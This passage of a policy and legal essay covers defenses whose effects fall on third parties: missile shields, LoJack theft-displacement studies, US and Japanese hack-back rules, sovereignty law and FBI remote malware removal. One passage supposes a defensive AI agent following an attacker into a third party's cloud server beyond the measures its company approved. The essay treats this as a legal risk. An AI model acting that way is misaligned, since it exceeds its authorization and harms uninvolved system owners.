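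Critics of the treaty argue the opposite. Spring (2000), in *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, argues that giving up missile defense encouraged the Soviet Union to build more missiles and seek the ability to win by striking first. This is possible because every added missile gets through to an undefended country, while only one in five gets through the shield in the example. Whether a rival builds more missiles or gives up depends largely on cost. The rival can't win the race if stopping a missile costs less than building one, and the shield's owner can't win it if stopping a missile costs more.

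History therefore provides some evidence that shields provoke countermeasures, but it can't be used to isolate the effect of the shields. It provides even less evidence about whether a shield would tempt anyone to strike first, because that depends on how leaders would behave in a crisis that has not occurred.

The dispute has returned with Golden Dome, an American plan for interceptors on the ground and in space. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Putin condemned it in a joint statement, according to The Star's *Xi and Putin unite to criticise US* (2026). They objected to a system that could destroy missiles in flight "and before they are launched", as quoted in The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*. Such a system would reduce both the number of missiles that survive to be launched and the number that get through.

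Golden Dome's effects may be less dramatic than its critics fear. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, from the think tank CSIS, calls it hard to imagine that China or Russia would launch a massive first strike because the United States decided to build the shield, though they may develop weapons to counter it. CNAS (2026), from another think tank, acknowledges that China's and Russia's more exotic weapons predate Golden Dome but still expects the system to fuel an arms race. It also urges American officials to decide whether the system should stop limited strikes or attacks by major nuclear powers. If Kent and Thaler are right, the system's effects depend heavily on that choice, and other countries would need some way to verify it.

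### Defending one network from inside another

In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, political scientist Ben Buchanan applies the security dilemma to computer networks and argues that states break into foreign networks partly to defend their own. A government that gets inside a hostile hacking unit's computers can learn what tools the unit is building and whom it plans to attack, then prepare its own systems. Serious operations also take a long time to set up, so a government that wants to be able to respond in a crisis has to gain access well beforehand.

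A state that discovers an intruder in its networks may not be able to tell from the code what the intruder wanted, because access that lets someone copy files may also let them delete files or shut the machine down. Fearing an attack, the state may break into the intruder's networks in return, for equally defensive reasons.

Unlike a missile shield, this kind of defense acts on third parties from the start, because it enters systems without their owners' consent. It is also harder to limit by treaty. An intrusion usually works only while it stays secret, so a government can't reassure its rival by showing what it has done.

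AI could ease or worsen this dilemma. If AI monitoring reliably catches intruders at home, governments have less need to look for them abroad. If AI can find a way into a foreign network in hours, governments also have less need to break in years ahead, but their targets will get less warning of an attack.

### How AI shifts the balance

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that AI favors attack or defense in general, though like Byrnes they think attackers often have an advantage. The same system may help attackers more in one field and defenders more in another. Much depends on who can use it, how easily they can modify it, how its developer releases it and what safeguards it has. Their framework covers effects on society as a whole. This helps in deciding whether to release a model, but it can hide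 who bears the harm. If a defense diverts an attack from a rich hospital to a poor one, the total harm may not change.

Models like Mythos Preview, which can both fix flaws and exploit them, are a hard case for Jervis's distinction. How the owner handles the flaws is more revealing. If a government reports a flaw to the software's maintainer and users install the fix, the government can no longer use that flaw against them. If it protects only its own machines and tells nobody, it becomes safer but also more dangerous to others. Rivals can see the flaws it reports but not the ones it keeps secret, so even a generous record of reporting is only partly reassuring.

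AI could also expose missile submarines, which deter attack because they are hard to find. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing progress ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made what would otherwise be a century of progress. The last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines would not yet have deployed, but sensing would already be fifty years ahead of what people expected at the end of that submarine's life.

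AI could plausibly make submarines easier to detect. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and AI can help separate that signal from noise and combine it with other clues. AI might also help discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea, though Pruet and colleagues report no confirmed breakthrough. The tenfold speedup is an assumption, and they stress that experts disagree widely about AI's effect on science. Navies would also have to build the detectors and test them at sea, which may take years even if the research goes quickly.

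An underwater sensor can threaten a rival without firing anything or touching the rival's property. Its owner might have a good defensive reason for it, such as protecting merchant ships from attack submarines. Jervis noted the same problem in the 1970s: a state could show restraint by giving up anti-submarine weapons, but it might want them to keep sea lanes open, or want to study them to learn whether its own missile submarines were safe. He thought it would be possible, but difficult, to design a force that protected shipping without endangering the other side's missile submarines.

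Better sensing would matter most in combination with other advances. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that AI-assisted research could help a state find submarines and mobile launchers, aim more precisely, and intercept the missiles that survive. In the missile example, 10 missiles survive and a shield stops 80% of them, so two get through in retaliation on average. Either cutting the survivors to 5 with better sensors or raising the shield's success rate to 90% reduces that average to one, and doing both reduces it to half a missile. A rival could underestimate the danger by judging each program separately, or panic by assuming that every program will succeed.

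Pruet and colleagues argue that a state that is behind in AI has little reason to attack the leader if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but may prefer attacking to waiting if they arrive suddenly and promise a decisive advantage. They also warn that important discoveries could happen inside a data center, where outsiders would see little. Jervis expected rivals to get some warning because new weapons take time to build and are hard to hide. Research done mostly on computers would shorten that warning.

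### Visible alarms and hidden trackers

Criminals also react to defenses, often by looking for an easier target. Ayres and Levitt (1997) point out in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* that barbed wire and deadbolts may simply send a burglar next door. A hidden precaution can instead protect the neighbors, because a criminal who can't tell who has it must be careful with everybody.

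Ayres and Levitt tested this idea with LoJack, a radio transmitter hidden in a car that lets police find the car after a theft. Nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has LoJack, so installing it doesn't make that car less likely to be stolen. If LoJack reduces theft, the benefit goes to car owners in general. The device reached Massachusetts in 1986, South Florida in 1988 and other markets later, so they could compare changes in theft as it spread.

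Car theft fell sharply in the central cities where LoJack was available, and by less in the rest of those states. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* reports declines of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in the Los Angeles area after LoJack arrived. Other causes may have contributed to these declines, but other crimes did not change appreciably, which makes it less likely that crime was falling generally or that car thieves had switched to other offenses. Ayres and Levitt estimated that an additional LoJack in a high-crime area brought society benefits worth up to 15 times its cost. Buyers received less than a tenth of the benefit, so too few people bought one.

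The study's main weakness is that nobody assigned LoJack to cities at random. If the company entered places where theft was unusually high, some of the decline might have happened anyway. The estimate also applies to a device that very few cars had, so the thousandth tracker in a neighborhood may not be as useful as the first.

Such a rare device could have a large effect because stolen cars often go to chop shops, illegal workshops that take them apart. If 2% of cars have a tracker, a shop that buys 50 stolen cars has about a 64% chance of getting at least one car with a tracker (1 − 0.98<sup>50</sup>). If that tracker leads the police to the shop, it protects many people who never bought LoJack.

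In Mexico, Ford had an exclusive deal to install LoJack in certain new models in some states, and its dealers advertised which ones, so thieves knew which cars to avoid. Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, compared thefts by model and state as the program expanded. Thefts of the protected models fell by about 55%, but a rise in thefts of unprotected cars in neighboring states offset most of that drop. The rise was especially large for models that came with LoJack in the state next door. Thefts did not change significantly in more distant states or among unprotected cars in the states with LoJack.

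The same transmitter therefore helped strangers when thieves couldn't tell which cars had it and harmed them when thieves could. The people who bought protected Fords did nothing wrong, and it would be unreasonable to make them ask car owners in the next state for permission. But a government choosing which precautions to subsidize has good reason to prefer those that also protect other people.

### Which AI defenses move attacks elsewhere

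An AI system that protects one company's website is like the advertised Ford if attackers can see that the site is a hard target and move on to others. Giving a powerful defensive model only to selected partners could also divert attacks to outsiders, especially if the developer publishes the partners' names. This risk is a reason to help outsiders too, but not to leave the partners exposed.

Hidden AI monitoring can work like LoJack did in American cities. Suppose 2% of networks have monitors that attackers can't detect, and a criminal uses the same new exploit on 50 random networks. The criminal has a 64% chance of hitting at least one monitor. Other networks benefit only if the monitor recognizes the attack, and they lose most of that benefit if its owner doesn't share the findings.

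A fix for widely used software protects everyone who installs it, whether or not they paid for the search that found the flaw. But attackers can study the fix to learn how to exploit machines that don't have it, and AI has made this much faster. People who are slow to install the fix may be worse off until they do, so a defender who publishes one should also help people install it.

The comparison with car theft may also fail for automated attackers. A thief can steal only one car at a time, so protecting one car may send the thief to a neighbor's. But if an automated attacker can try every vulnerable network at once, securing one network doesn't cause an attack on the next, because that attack would have happened anyway. Attackers who still need people to choose victims or negotiate ransoms can handle fewer attacks at once, so they are more likely to switch targets.

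The LoJack studies have no well-known counterpart for AI defenses. A similar study would need to track attacks on unprotected organizations as well as protected ones. If a hospital with a new AI defense reports half as many break-ins, researchers can't tell from its records alone whether the attackers gave up or attacked a nearby clinic instead.

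## What the law lets defenders do on systems they do not own

A company usually breaks no law when its new defenses lead attackers to target a neighbor instead. Anti-hacking laws cover only whether the person who entered or changed a computer had permission. They let defenders do most things on their own systems and those of consenting partners, but very little elsewhere. Most legal disputes are about who can give permission when the owner hasn't.

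### Authorization in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding one's authorized access. It also forbids intentionally damaging a computer by sending it code or commands without authorization. The law covers computers abroad if their use affects American commerce or communications. It has no exception for victims, so a hospital that breaks into an attacker's server to see what was stolen may be committing the same crime as the attacker.

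In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, doubt that the ruling helps defenders who enter an attacker's system without permission. Since the ruling depended on whether Van Buren had access and not on his motive, a defender's good motive shouldn't make a break-in authorized.

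The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) lets a private organization use "defensive measures" on its own systems, or on another organization's systems with that organization's written consent, regardless of other laws. But its definition of a defensive measure excludes anything that destroys, disables, gives unauthorized access to or substantially harms a system whose owner hasn't consented.

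Under this Act, the hospital can repair its own router, and the clinic's once the clinic agrees in writing, but it gets no protection for repairing the stranger's. The exclusion depends on a measure's effects, so software that stays on the hospital's network is still not a defensive measure if it wrecks someone else's server.

Raghavan and colleagues' rule of thumb is that defenders can do most things inside their own networks but take on legal risk when they reach outside. In one of their examples, criminals try to trick a company's chief financial officer into sending them money. The company's security team can generally set up a fake website that asks the criminals for their bank details and records their internet address and whatever else they send. But if the company plants a tracking file that keeps reporting after a thief has copied it to another computer, it may violate the CFAA,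 and software that records the thief's keystrokes could also break wiretapping laws. An American company that copied Georgia's trap, by putting spyware in an archive for the hacker to steal, would take a serious legal risk.

AI agents could cross this boundary by accident. Suppose an attacker takes over a server inside a company's network, and the company's defensive agent responds with measures the company approved in advance. If the agent then follows the attacker to a rented cloud machine and takes the same measures there, it has entered a third party's system. Raghavan and colleagues warn that the company can't escape liability on the grounds that software made the decision, and that the network's operator and the agent's developer could be liable too. They apply the same limit to Mythos, which a company could use to find a flaw in criminals' ransomware and clean its own machines, but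 not to attack the criminals' servers.

Companies that want to go further can ask a court, as Microsoft did before it acted against two botnets in 2012. The next year it worked with the FBI against a botnet used to steal more than $500 million from financial institutions. In 2020 it obtained an emergency order to disable the internet addresses of the servers that controlled another botnet, Trickbot. Its claims rested partly on copyright and trademark law, which gave it grounds to sue the people running the botnet. Google used court orders in 2026 to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, a network that routed traffic through household devices. In such cases a judge sees evidence first, and the companies that control the addresses can usually carry out the order without anyone breaking into a system. (The FBI can also obtain search warrants to alter infected machines remotely.) However,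 an American court has little power over a hosting company in a country that ignores its orders.

Congress has kept CISA 2015 in force with short extensions. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the latest lasts until December 11, 2026, and that banks, utilities and other industries want the Act's liability protections to run through 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who insists that a long-term renewal include a provision on speech. If the Act lapsed, companies would take more legal risk by sharing information about attacks, but hacking back would be no more legal, because the CFAA would still apply.

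### The American program for vetted companies

In March 2026 the Trump administration published a cyber strategy that promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks". An analysis in Lawfare called this a substantial shift in federal policy. But *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Olsen, Geltzer and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the strategy left the anti-hacking laws unchanged. CyberScoop reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later said he was not talking about companies "engaging in a cyber offensive campaign".

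Five months later, the administration announced something close to that. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a memorandum President Trump signed on August 12, orders a program in which vetted American companies hack foreign criminal groups under government control.

A company joins by signing a contract with the Department of Justice or the Department of Homeland Security. It may also make commercial agreements with federal, state and local agencies, and with other businesses, which pass on what they learn about threats in their normal work. It then proposes an operation to the National Coordination Center, which runs the program. Two executive directors, one from each department, must review every proposal and consult each other. The company may act only after receiving written approval and direction.

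The memorandum allows two kinds of operation. In a "Cyber Surveillance Operation", the company secretly collects information from a system without its owner's authorization. In a "Cyber Effects Operation", it manipulates, disrupts, degrades or destroys systems, the data on them or the physical equipment they control. Surveillance may include some manipulation or temporary disruption of the system to gain access, provided the company doesn't intend to cause physical effects or affect whether the equipment can be used.

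The directors may not approve an operation that would have "Critical Outcomes", meaning that it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. The memorandum doesn't make clear whether anyone more senior could approve one. Because the ban covers only likely outcomes, the directors could still approve many operations that together carry a high risk. If each of 100 operations had an independent 2% chance of killing someone, none would be likely to, but the chance of at least one death would be about 87% (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>). A company that comes to believe an approved operation "may" have such an outcome, a lower threshold than "likely", must report it immediately, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require the company to stop the operation.

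The program targets foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against the United States, its people or its interests, unless they are an institutional part of a foreign government or operate wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group has no such connection unless clear intelligence establishes one. A gang that takes some orders from a foreign intelligence service but otherwise works for itself would still be a permissible target. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* describes state-associated groups as off limits, which overstates the memo's restriction.

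The departments may require a company to put up a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's client alert, lists the bond as a requirement, but the memorandum lets the departments decide whether to require it. The memorandum also doesn't direct any of the money to people whose systems the company damages. The bond may make companies more careful, but it doesn't provide the compensation that Nozick thought people were owed when others put them at risk.

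The memorandum does not require anyone to ask a foreign owner for consent or to tell the owner afterwards. It also does not require the consent of the country where the machine is, though the program must comply with the United States' international obligations. Americans get more protection. Operations aimed at them need any authorization the law requires, including a judge's if necessary, and a company that hits an American or a computer in the United States by mistake must stop, limit the damage and report it. If criminals have hijacked a hospital's server in Lyon, a company that disrupts it has the same duty to stop only if it has gone beyond what the directors approved, which may include an attack on that server.

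Many of the safeguards depend on operating procedures that the directors had to write by October 11, and the directors can't approve any operation without them. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still moving to staff the program's leadership and hadn't settled how to pay or protect the companies, so companies probably hadn't begun operations by then. Some of the procedures must follow a classified annex, so the public may never see all of them.

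### The argument over hacking back

The administration's case is mainly about the scale of the crime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, puts Americans' reported losses to cyber-enabled crime at more than $20.8 billion in 2025. It also reports that one in seven young people who had experienced sextortion as minors harmed themselves in response. The administration says that the criminals thrive because they are abroad and face no meaningful consequences, and that American companies have the skill and capacity to change that.

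CSIS gives the program qualified support. Some companies have intelligence capabilities comparable to a state's, and CSIS thinks they could help act faster and on a larger scale against ransomware gangs and the East Asian compounds where criminals run online scams. These are good reasons to want the companies' help, but the losses from these crimes don't show how much harm the program would prevent. A gang that loses a server can often rent another, and nobody has yet shown that breaking into criminals' servers works better than taking them down through the courts.

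Critics have long compared hacking back to vigilantism. After the March strategy came out, security expert Schneier (2026) called hacking back "an incredibly dumb idea" in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* He argues that counterattack is a normal tactic in war but amounts to revenge in peacetime, because it punishes people whom no court has found guilty. The counterattacker may also target the wrong person, because the computer that seems to be the source of an attack may itself be hijacked.

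The August program answers part of this objection. A company can't choose a target and strike on its own authority. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Trump Administration Directs Establishment of Program for Private-Sector Participation in Cyber Operations* (2026), found that the memorandum does not appear to authorize independent hacking back. Aaron Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, expect most participants to be defense and intelligence contractors and small firms specializing in offensive work, rather than victims. Someone other than the victim will therefore decide whether to act.

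The approval process doesn't answer Schneier's point about a fair trial. The officials who approve operations have the job of disrupting criminals, and no judge has to hear the evidence unless some other law requires it. Locke's worry about judging one's own case also still applies, though less strongly, because a company may propose a target while it has a commercial agreement with that target's victims, as long as it discloses the agreement to the government. A court, or a committee independent of both departments, would be a better check.

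Bystanders are at risk even when the directors identify the right criminals and those criminals use no hijacked machines. Raghavan and colleagues point out that if the criminals rent a virtual machine in the cloud, an operation against it may affect the underlying physical computer, which other customers share. The administration replies that "rigorous procedures" will govern each operation. The planned procedures include standard templates for identifying targets and a check with other agencies, which may reduce mistakes. But the memorandum asks officials to consider other US government interests and does not mention the interests of the other customers.

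It can also be hard to tell a criminal from a state. CSIS notes that Russian criminal groups overlap extensively with state-sponsored hackers, that North Korea's government commits cybercrime to evade sanctions, and that some Chinese state hackers also steal for themselves. Working out who is behind an operation can take months, and by then it may be too late to stop it. The memorandum's presumption saves that time but raises the risk of hitting a government's hackers by mistake. CSIS would instead have the government give companies a list of permitted targets and the intelligence behind it. That would be slower, but it would make the government, which has the best intelligence, responsible for getting the target right.

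A government or gang hit in this way may retaliate. In *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, Coker (2026) reported warnings about escalation and misattribution. Raghavan and colleagues write that when American authorities disrupted the Chinese hacking group Flax Typhoon, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and gave up only when they realized whom they were attacking. They add that private companies won't have that protection. CSIS reports that companies fear for their employees' safety, particularly if the program targets Mexican drug cartels. The law firm Steptoe warns that retaliation could also reach companies that never joined. Those companies would bear a risk from someone else's defense, as did owners of unprotected cars in states next to those where Ford used LoJack, though here the defender would have provoked the criminals.

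Cairncross has argued that letting businesses help deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*). Even if he is right, many of the people whose machines the businesses enter will not be Americans.

### What a company risks by taking part

A presidential memorandum can't repeal a statute, so the companies need an exception in the CFAA itself. The statute exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of law enforcement and intelligence agencies. Cooley thinks it is unclear how far this exemption covers private companies acting for the government. If a court read it narrowly, a bystander could sue the company for damages, and the memorandum gives the company no enforceable right against the government.

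American states have their own computer crime laws, which the memorandum doesn't mention. Cooper and Chertoff explain that contractors may have immunity from some state lawsuits for following government orders, but the Supreme Court recently ruled that this immunity doesn't cover conduct the government didn't order or authorize. An AI agent that exceeds its limits is doing something nobody approved, so the company using it could lose that protection. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, expects autonomous tools to make such overruns more likely and to outpace human oversight. The memorandum nevertheless encourages the National Coordination Center to automate parts of the program where appropriate.

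Foreign criminal law is a more basic obstacle. Most countries make it a crime to enter a computer on their territory without authorization, even if the hacker is abroad. Cooley points out that a contract with the American government gives no immunity from those laws. An employee who carried out an approved operation against a server in Germany could be prosecuted on a later visit there. Germany would then be enforcing a requirement for the owner's consent that the American program leaves out.

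CSIS recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for a year and then reconsider. The protection would attract companies, but unless the government agreed to pay for damage, it would also take away one of the few remedies bystanders have. CSIS also suggests beginning with a limited pilot, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets, which seems safer. A mistake in that pilot would be unlikely to shut down a hospital, and if it took an innocent person's money, the government could return it.

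### Japan's law on neutralizing servers

Japan's active cyberdefense program keeps operations on systems that others own within the government. Parliament passed the legislation for the program in May 2025, including amendments to the laws that govern the police and the Self-Defense Forces. Specially designated police officers can tell a server's administrator to remove a harmful program or, if necessary, enter the server and neutralize the program themselves. They may do so only in urgent cases, when inaction could lead to serious harm to people's lives, health or property.

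When the server may be abroad, only National Police Agency officers can act, and they must consult the foreign minister first. The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces to join the police against an especially sophisticated and organized foreign attack on important government or infrastructure systems.

An independent oversight committee must normally approve each operation beforehand. If there is no time to ask, the police can act first and notify the committee afterwards for review. The protection this gives will depend on how often the police treat a case as too urgent to wait. When attacks unfold in seconds, the police could come to use the exception routinely, and the approval requirement would then give little protection.

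The powers to neutralize servers are already in force. Separate powers to collect and analyze communications data without users' consent are due to take effect by late 2027, and should help the government find the servers.

| | American program | Japanese law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Presidential memorandum | Legislation passed by parliament |
| Who enters the system | Vetted companies under government control | Police and Self-Defense Forces |
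| Who approves | Officials from two departments, in writing | An independent committee, beforehand unless the case is urgent |
| Permitted targets | Foreign criminal groups, which officials presume are not part of a state | Servers involved in serious attacks, whoever runs them |
| Foreign owner's consent | Not required | Not required |
| Status | Still being staffed in mid-October 2026 | In force since October 1, 2026 |

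Japan's system has a clearer democratic basis and a more independent check than the American one. Japanese police also have no clients who might pay them to choose a target. But consulting Japan's foreign minister does not replace asking the owner's government.

### Does entering a foreign system breach sovereignty?

Under international law, a state may not send its police into another country to make arrests or seize evidence without that country's consent. Governments disagree about whether a similar rule applies when they remotely access a computer there without causing damage.

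*Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research center, is the best-known attempt to set out what international law allows in cyber operations. It isn't binding. The experts treated sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break. They agreed that causing physical damage in another state can break it, and most thought disabling equipment can too, at least if it then needs repair or replacement. They could not agree about anything milder, such as installing a back door, deleting data without affecting how a system works, or knocking a website offline for a while. They also thought that spying does not in itself break international law, though the way a state does it might.

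Another of the experts' tests matters more for the American and Japanese programs. In their view, a state also breaches sovereignty if it takes over a function that belongs to another government, even if it damages nothing. Their example is a law enforcement agency that takes control of a botnet's command servers in another country, without that country's consent, to collect evidence. The American memorandum presents its operations as part of federal law enforcement, which helps them fit the CFAA's exemption but makes them look more like this example.

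Britain accepts sovereignty as a principle but denies that it creates a specific ban on cyber operations beyond the existing ban on intervention, a position its attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out in a 2018 speech. Unlawful intervention requires coercing a state in matters it is entitled to decide for itself, for example by manipulating its elections. Silently deleting malware from a criminal's server would probably not qualify. On this view, whether the operation is lawful depends largely on the meaning of "coercion", which neither international lawyers nor philosophers have settled. The US Defense Department took a similar position in 2020, when its general counsel found too little state practice to conclude that international law generally forbids such operations.

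France takes almost the opposite view. Its armed forces ministry stated in a 2019 paper that any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state, or any effect a state produces on French territory by digital means, may be at least a breach of sovereignty. Under this view, an American company that entered the hijacked hospital server in Lyon on the US government's instructions could be breaking international law even if the hospital noticed nothing.

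The British view is more practical, because states constantly spy on each other's networks and a rule that everyone breaks has little value. But it gives the owner's state no grounds for complaint until the damage becomes serious. The French view better protects people who haven't consented, though France's own intelligence services would struggle to comply if other countries held them to it. Japan also accepts that a cyber operation can breach sovereignty without amounting to intervention, so it needs a justification for at least some of the operations its new law allows.

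The simplest justification is the consent of the state where the server is. That state can ask the hosting company to act, or let foreign police do so. The Convention on Cybercrime, which the United States and Japan have joined, expressly allows police to reach data in another member country without its government's permission if the data is public, or if someone with lawful authority to disclose it agrees. The convention neither permits nor forbids going further, and it provides no legal basis for a defender to disable a server against its owner's wishes.

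### What countermeasures require

A state can sometimes justify an otherwise unlawful act as a countermeasure, which is a response to another state's breach of international law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the main conditions in 2001. The other state must be responsible for the original breach. The response must aim to make that state comply with its obligations, not to punish it, and must be proportionate to the injury. It must not involve force, should be reversible as far as possible, and must end when the other state complies. Before acting, the injured state should normally call on the other to stop, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.

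These conditions are hard to meet when the attacker is a criminal group. If a gang in another country attacks a hospital, the attack counts as that country's act only if its government instructed, directed or controlled the gang, or later adopted the gang's conduct as its own. Under the American program, targets are presumed not to be part of a state. This makes an operation easier to approve but harder to justify as a countermeasure, because there may be no state whose wrongdoing it responds to.

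A government could argue that the other country broke the law by knowingly letting the gang use its territory. The Tallinn experts and France accept a duty to prevent this, often called due diligence, but Britain doubts that states have yet established such a specific rule for cyber operations. The American and British view of sovereignty helps a country that wants to act against foreign servers, but the two governments' doubts about duties such as due diligence make it harder to hold the host country responsible. Even where the duty exists, a country that didn't know about the gang or is already trying to stop it has probably not breached the duty.

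Giving notice is another difficulty, because a criminal who hears about a planned operation can move to another server within minutes. Britain and France both deny that a state must always give warning. Their position is sensible for a brief operation against an attack in progress. It is less convincing for a surveillance operation that lasts for months, since a government with that much time could usually have asked the host country for help.

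A state that can't rely on countermeasures may plead necessity, which doesn't require wrongdoing by another state. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger, and it must not seriously harm another state's essential interests. Japan's expert panel considered necessity easier to invoke than countermeasures because the police wouldn't first have to prove that a state was behind an attack.

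Companies have no right of their own to take countermeasures, but a state may use them to carry out its response and is responsible for what they do on its instructions. The law is also unsettled on whether one state can take countermeasures on behalf of another. Estonia supports this, partly because small countries may be unable to respond alone, while France's 2019 paper rejects it. An ally that asks for help can invite defenders into its own networks, but on the French view it can't give them its right to take countermeasures against a server elsewhere.

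## Cases of security fixes made on other people's machines

For more than twenty years, defenders have gone into strangers' computers to repair them. In the best-known early case, they did so without anyone's permission. More recently, the FBI has done it repeatedly with warrants from American judges.

### A worm that installed patches

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Microsoft Windows, although Microsoft had published a patch about a month earlier. Someone then released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster and tried to download Microsoft's patch, install it and restart the computer (Naraine, 2003, *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*). Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called it an apparently misguided attempt to do good.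 According to Smarter MSP, its author set it to delete itself on January 1, 2004.

Welchia did most of its damage as it spread. It looked for new machines by sending pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, and so many infected computers did this at once that they clogged their networks. Welchia also used a second Windows flaw, so a company that had patched the first could still be infected. The security firm Symantec raised the worm's threat rating from 2 to 4 out of 5, and administrators had to go from desk to desk removing it. Microsoft warned that the worm installed the patch improperly, so even the computers it had patched may have needed more work.

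Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that the worm nearly halted web services on 50,000 US Navy PCs. Updated antivirus software had kept Blaster out of the Navy's network, so Welchia had no Blaster infections to remove there. The Navy was also about to install the patch, but was testing it first because earlier patches had caused problems. Afterwards an officer said he wished the Navy had installed it two days sooner. By then he agreed with the worm's author about the patch, but the author had known nothing about the Navy's other defenses or its reasons for waiting.

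Weaver (2003), in *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, thought that reports of the Navy's trouble should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The episode is strong evidence against self-spreading fixes but weaker evidence against repairing strangers' machines in general, because a defender can send a fix to a list of infected computers without making each one search for more.

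### One warrant for many computers

The FBI's fixes depend on Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants. A federal judge can normally authorize a search only within their own district, and the country has 94 districts. A large botnet, a network of infected devices under someone's remote control, may have victims in all of them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024), the Department of Justice told the rules-drafting committee that coordinating 94 simultaneous warrants would be impossible in practice.

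An amendment that took effect in December 2016 lets a single magistrate judge authorize remote access to computers inside or outside the judge's district. The investigation must concern the part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act that forbids damaging computers, and the damaged computers must be in at least five districts. Malware counts as damage because it impairs a computer's integrity.

Rule 41 covers searching computers and seizing or copying data but doesn't mention repairs, so the FBI describes a repair as a seizure. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, from December 2023, sets out this reasoning for a botnet of home and office routers. Hackers had used the routers to commit crimes, so the government could seize them as tools of a crime. Deleting the malware and changing a few settings was a less intrusive way to do that than collecting every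 router. The owners' innocence didn't matter, because the Supreme Court held in *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978) that police may search the property of people they don't suspect.

To justify a seizure warrant, the FBI had to argue that the operation would meaningfully interfere with the owners' possession of their routers. That was in tension with its need to show that the operation was safe, which meant arguing that the routers would go on working as before.

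None of this reasoning depends on the owners' consent. A judge must issue the warrant if an agent shows probable cause, roughly a fair probability that the computers hold evidence or tools of a crime. The judge doesn't have to find that the owners would welcome the repair, and the owners can't object because they don't yet know about it. They have some protection because a warrant must describe exactly what agents may search and seize. The Exchange warrant described below, for example, did not allow agents to alter how the servers worked, beyond deleting the hackers' scripts.

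The warrants covered only computers in the United States, even when most of the victims were elsewhere. This is most likely because the "five or more districts" are American ones, and an American judge has no clear authority over a router in Toronto. Entering that router without Canada's consent would also raise the dispute over sovereignty, which governments have not settled. The FBI can keep to the limit only as well as it knows where each machine is. It used public registration records and internet addresses to locate the Exchange servers, and described them as "presumptively" in the United States.

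### What the FBI changed

In early 2021 hackers broke into servers running Microsoft Exchange, a widely used email program, and left behind web shells, small scripts that let them get back in. Microsoft attributed the first attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Court-Authorized Effort to Disrupt Exploitation of Microsoft Exchange Server* reports that public warnings and free detection tools helped owners clean thousands of computers, but that hundreds of web shells remained at the end of March.

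The FBI thought most of the remaining owners were unlikely to remove the scripts themselves. Each script had a unique name and location, which made it hard to find, and some owners lacked the skill to remove it, according to an FBI affidavit attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). In April, agents used passwords to open the scripts, copied them as evidence and told the servers to delete them. TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers* pointed out that the owners had not agreed to this or been told about it. The FBI did not patch the original flaw or look for other malware, so hackers could have broken into the same servers again. The department called the removal successful, but an FBI notice more cautiously said that agents had cleaned "as many systems as [they were] able to".

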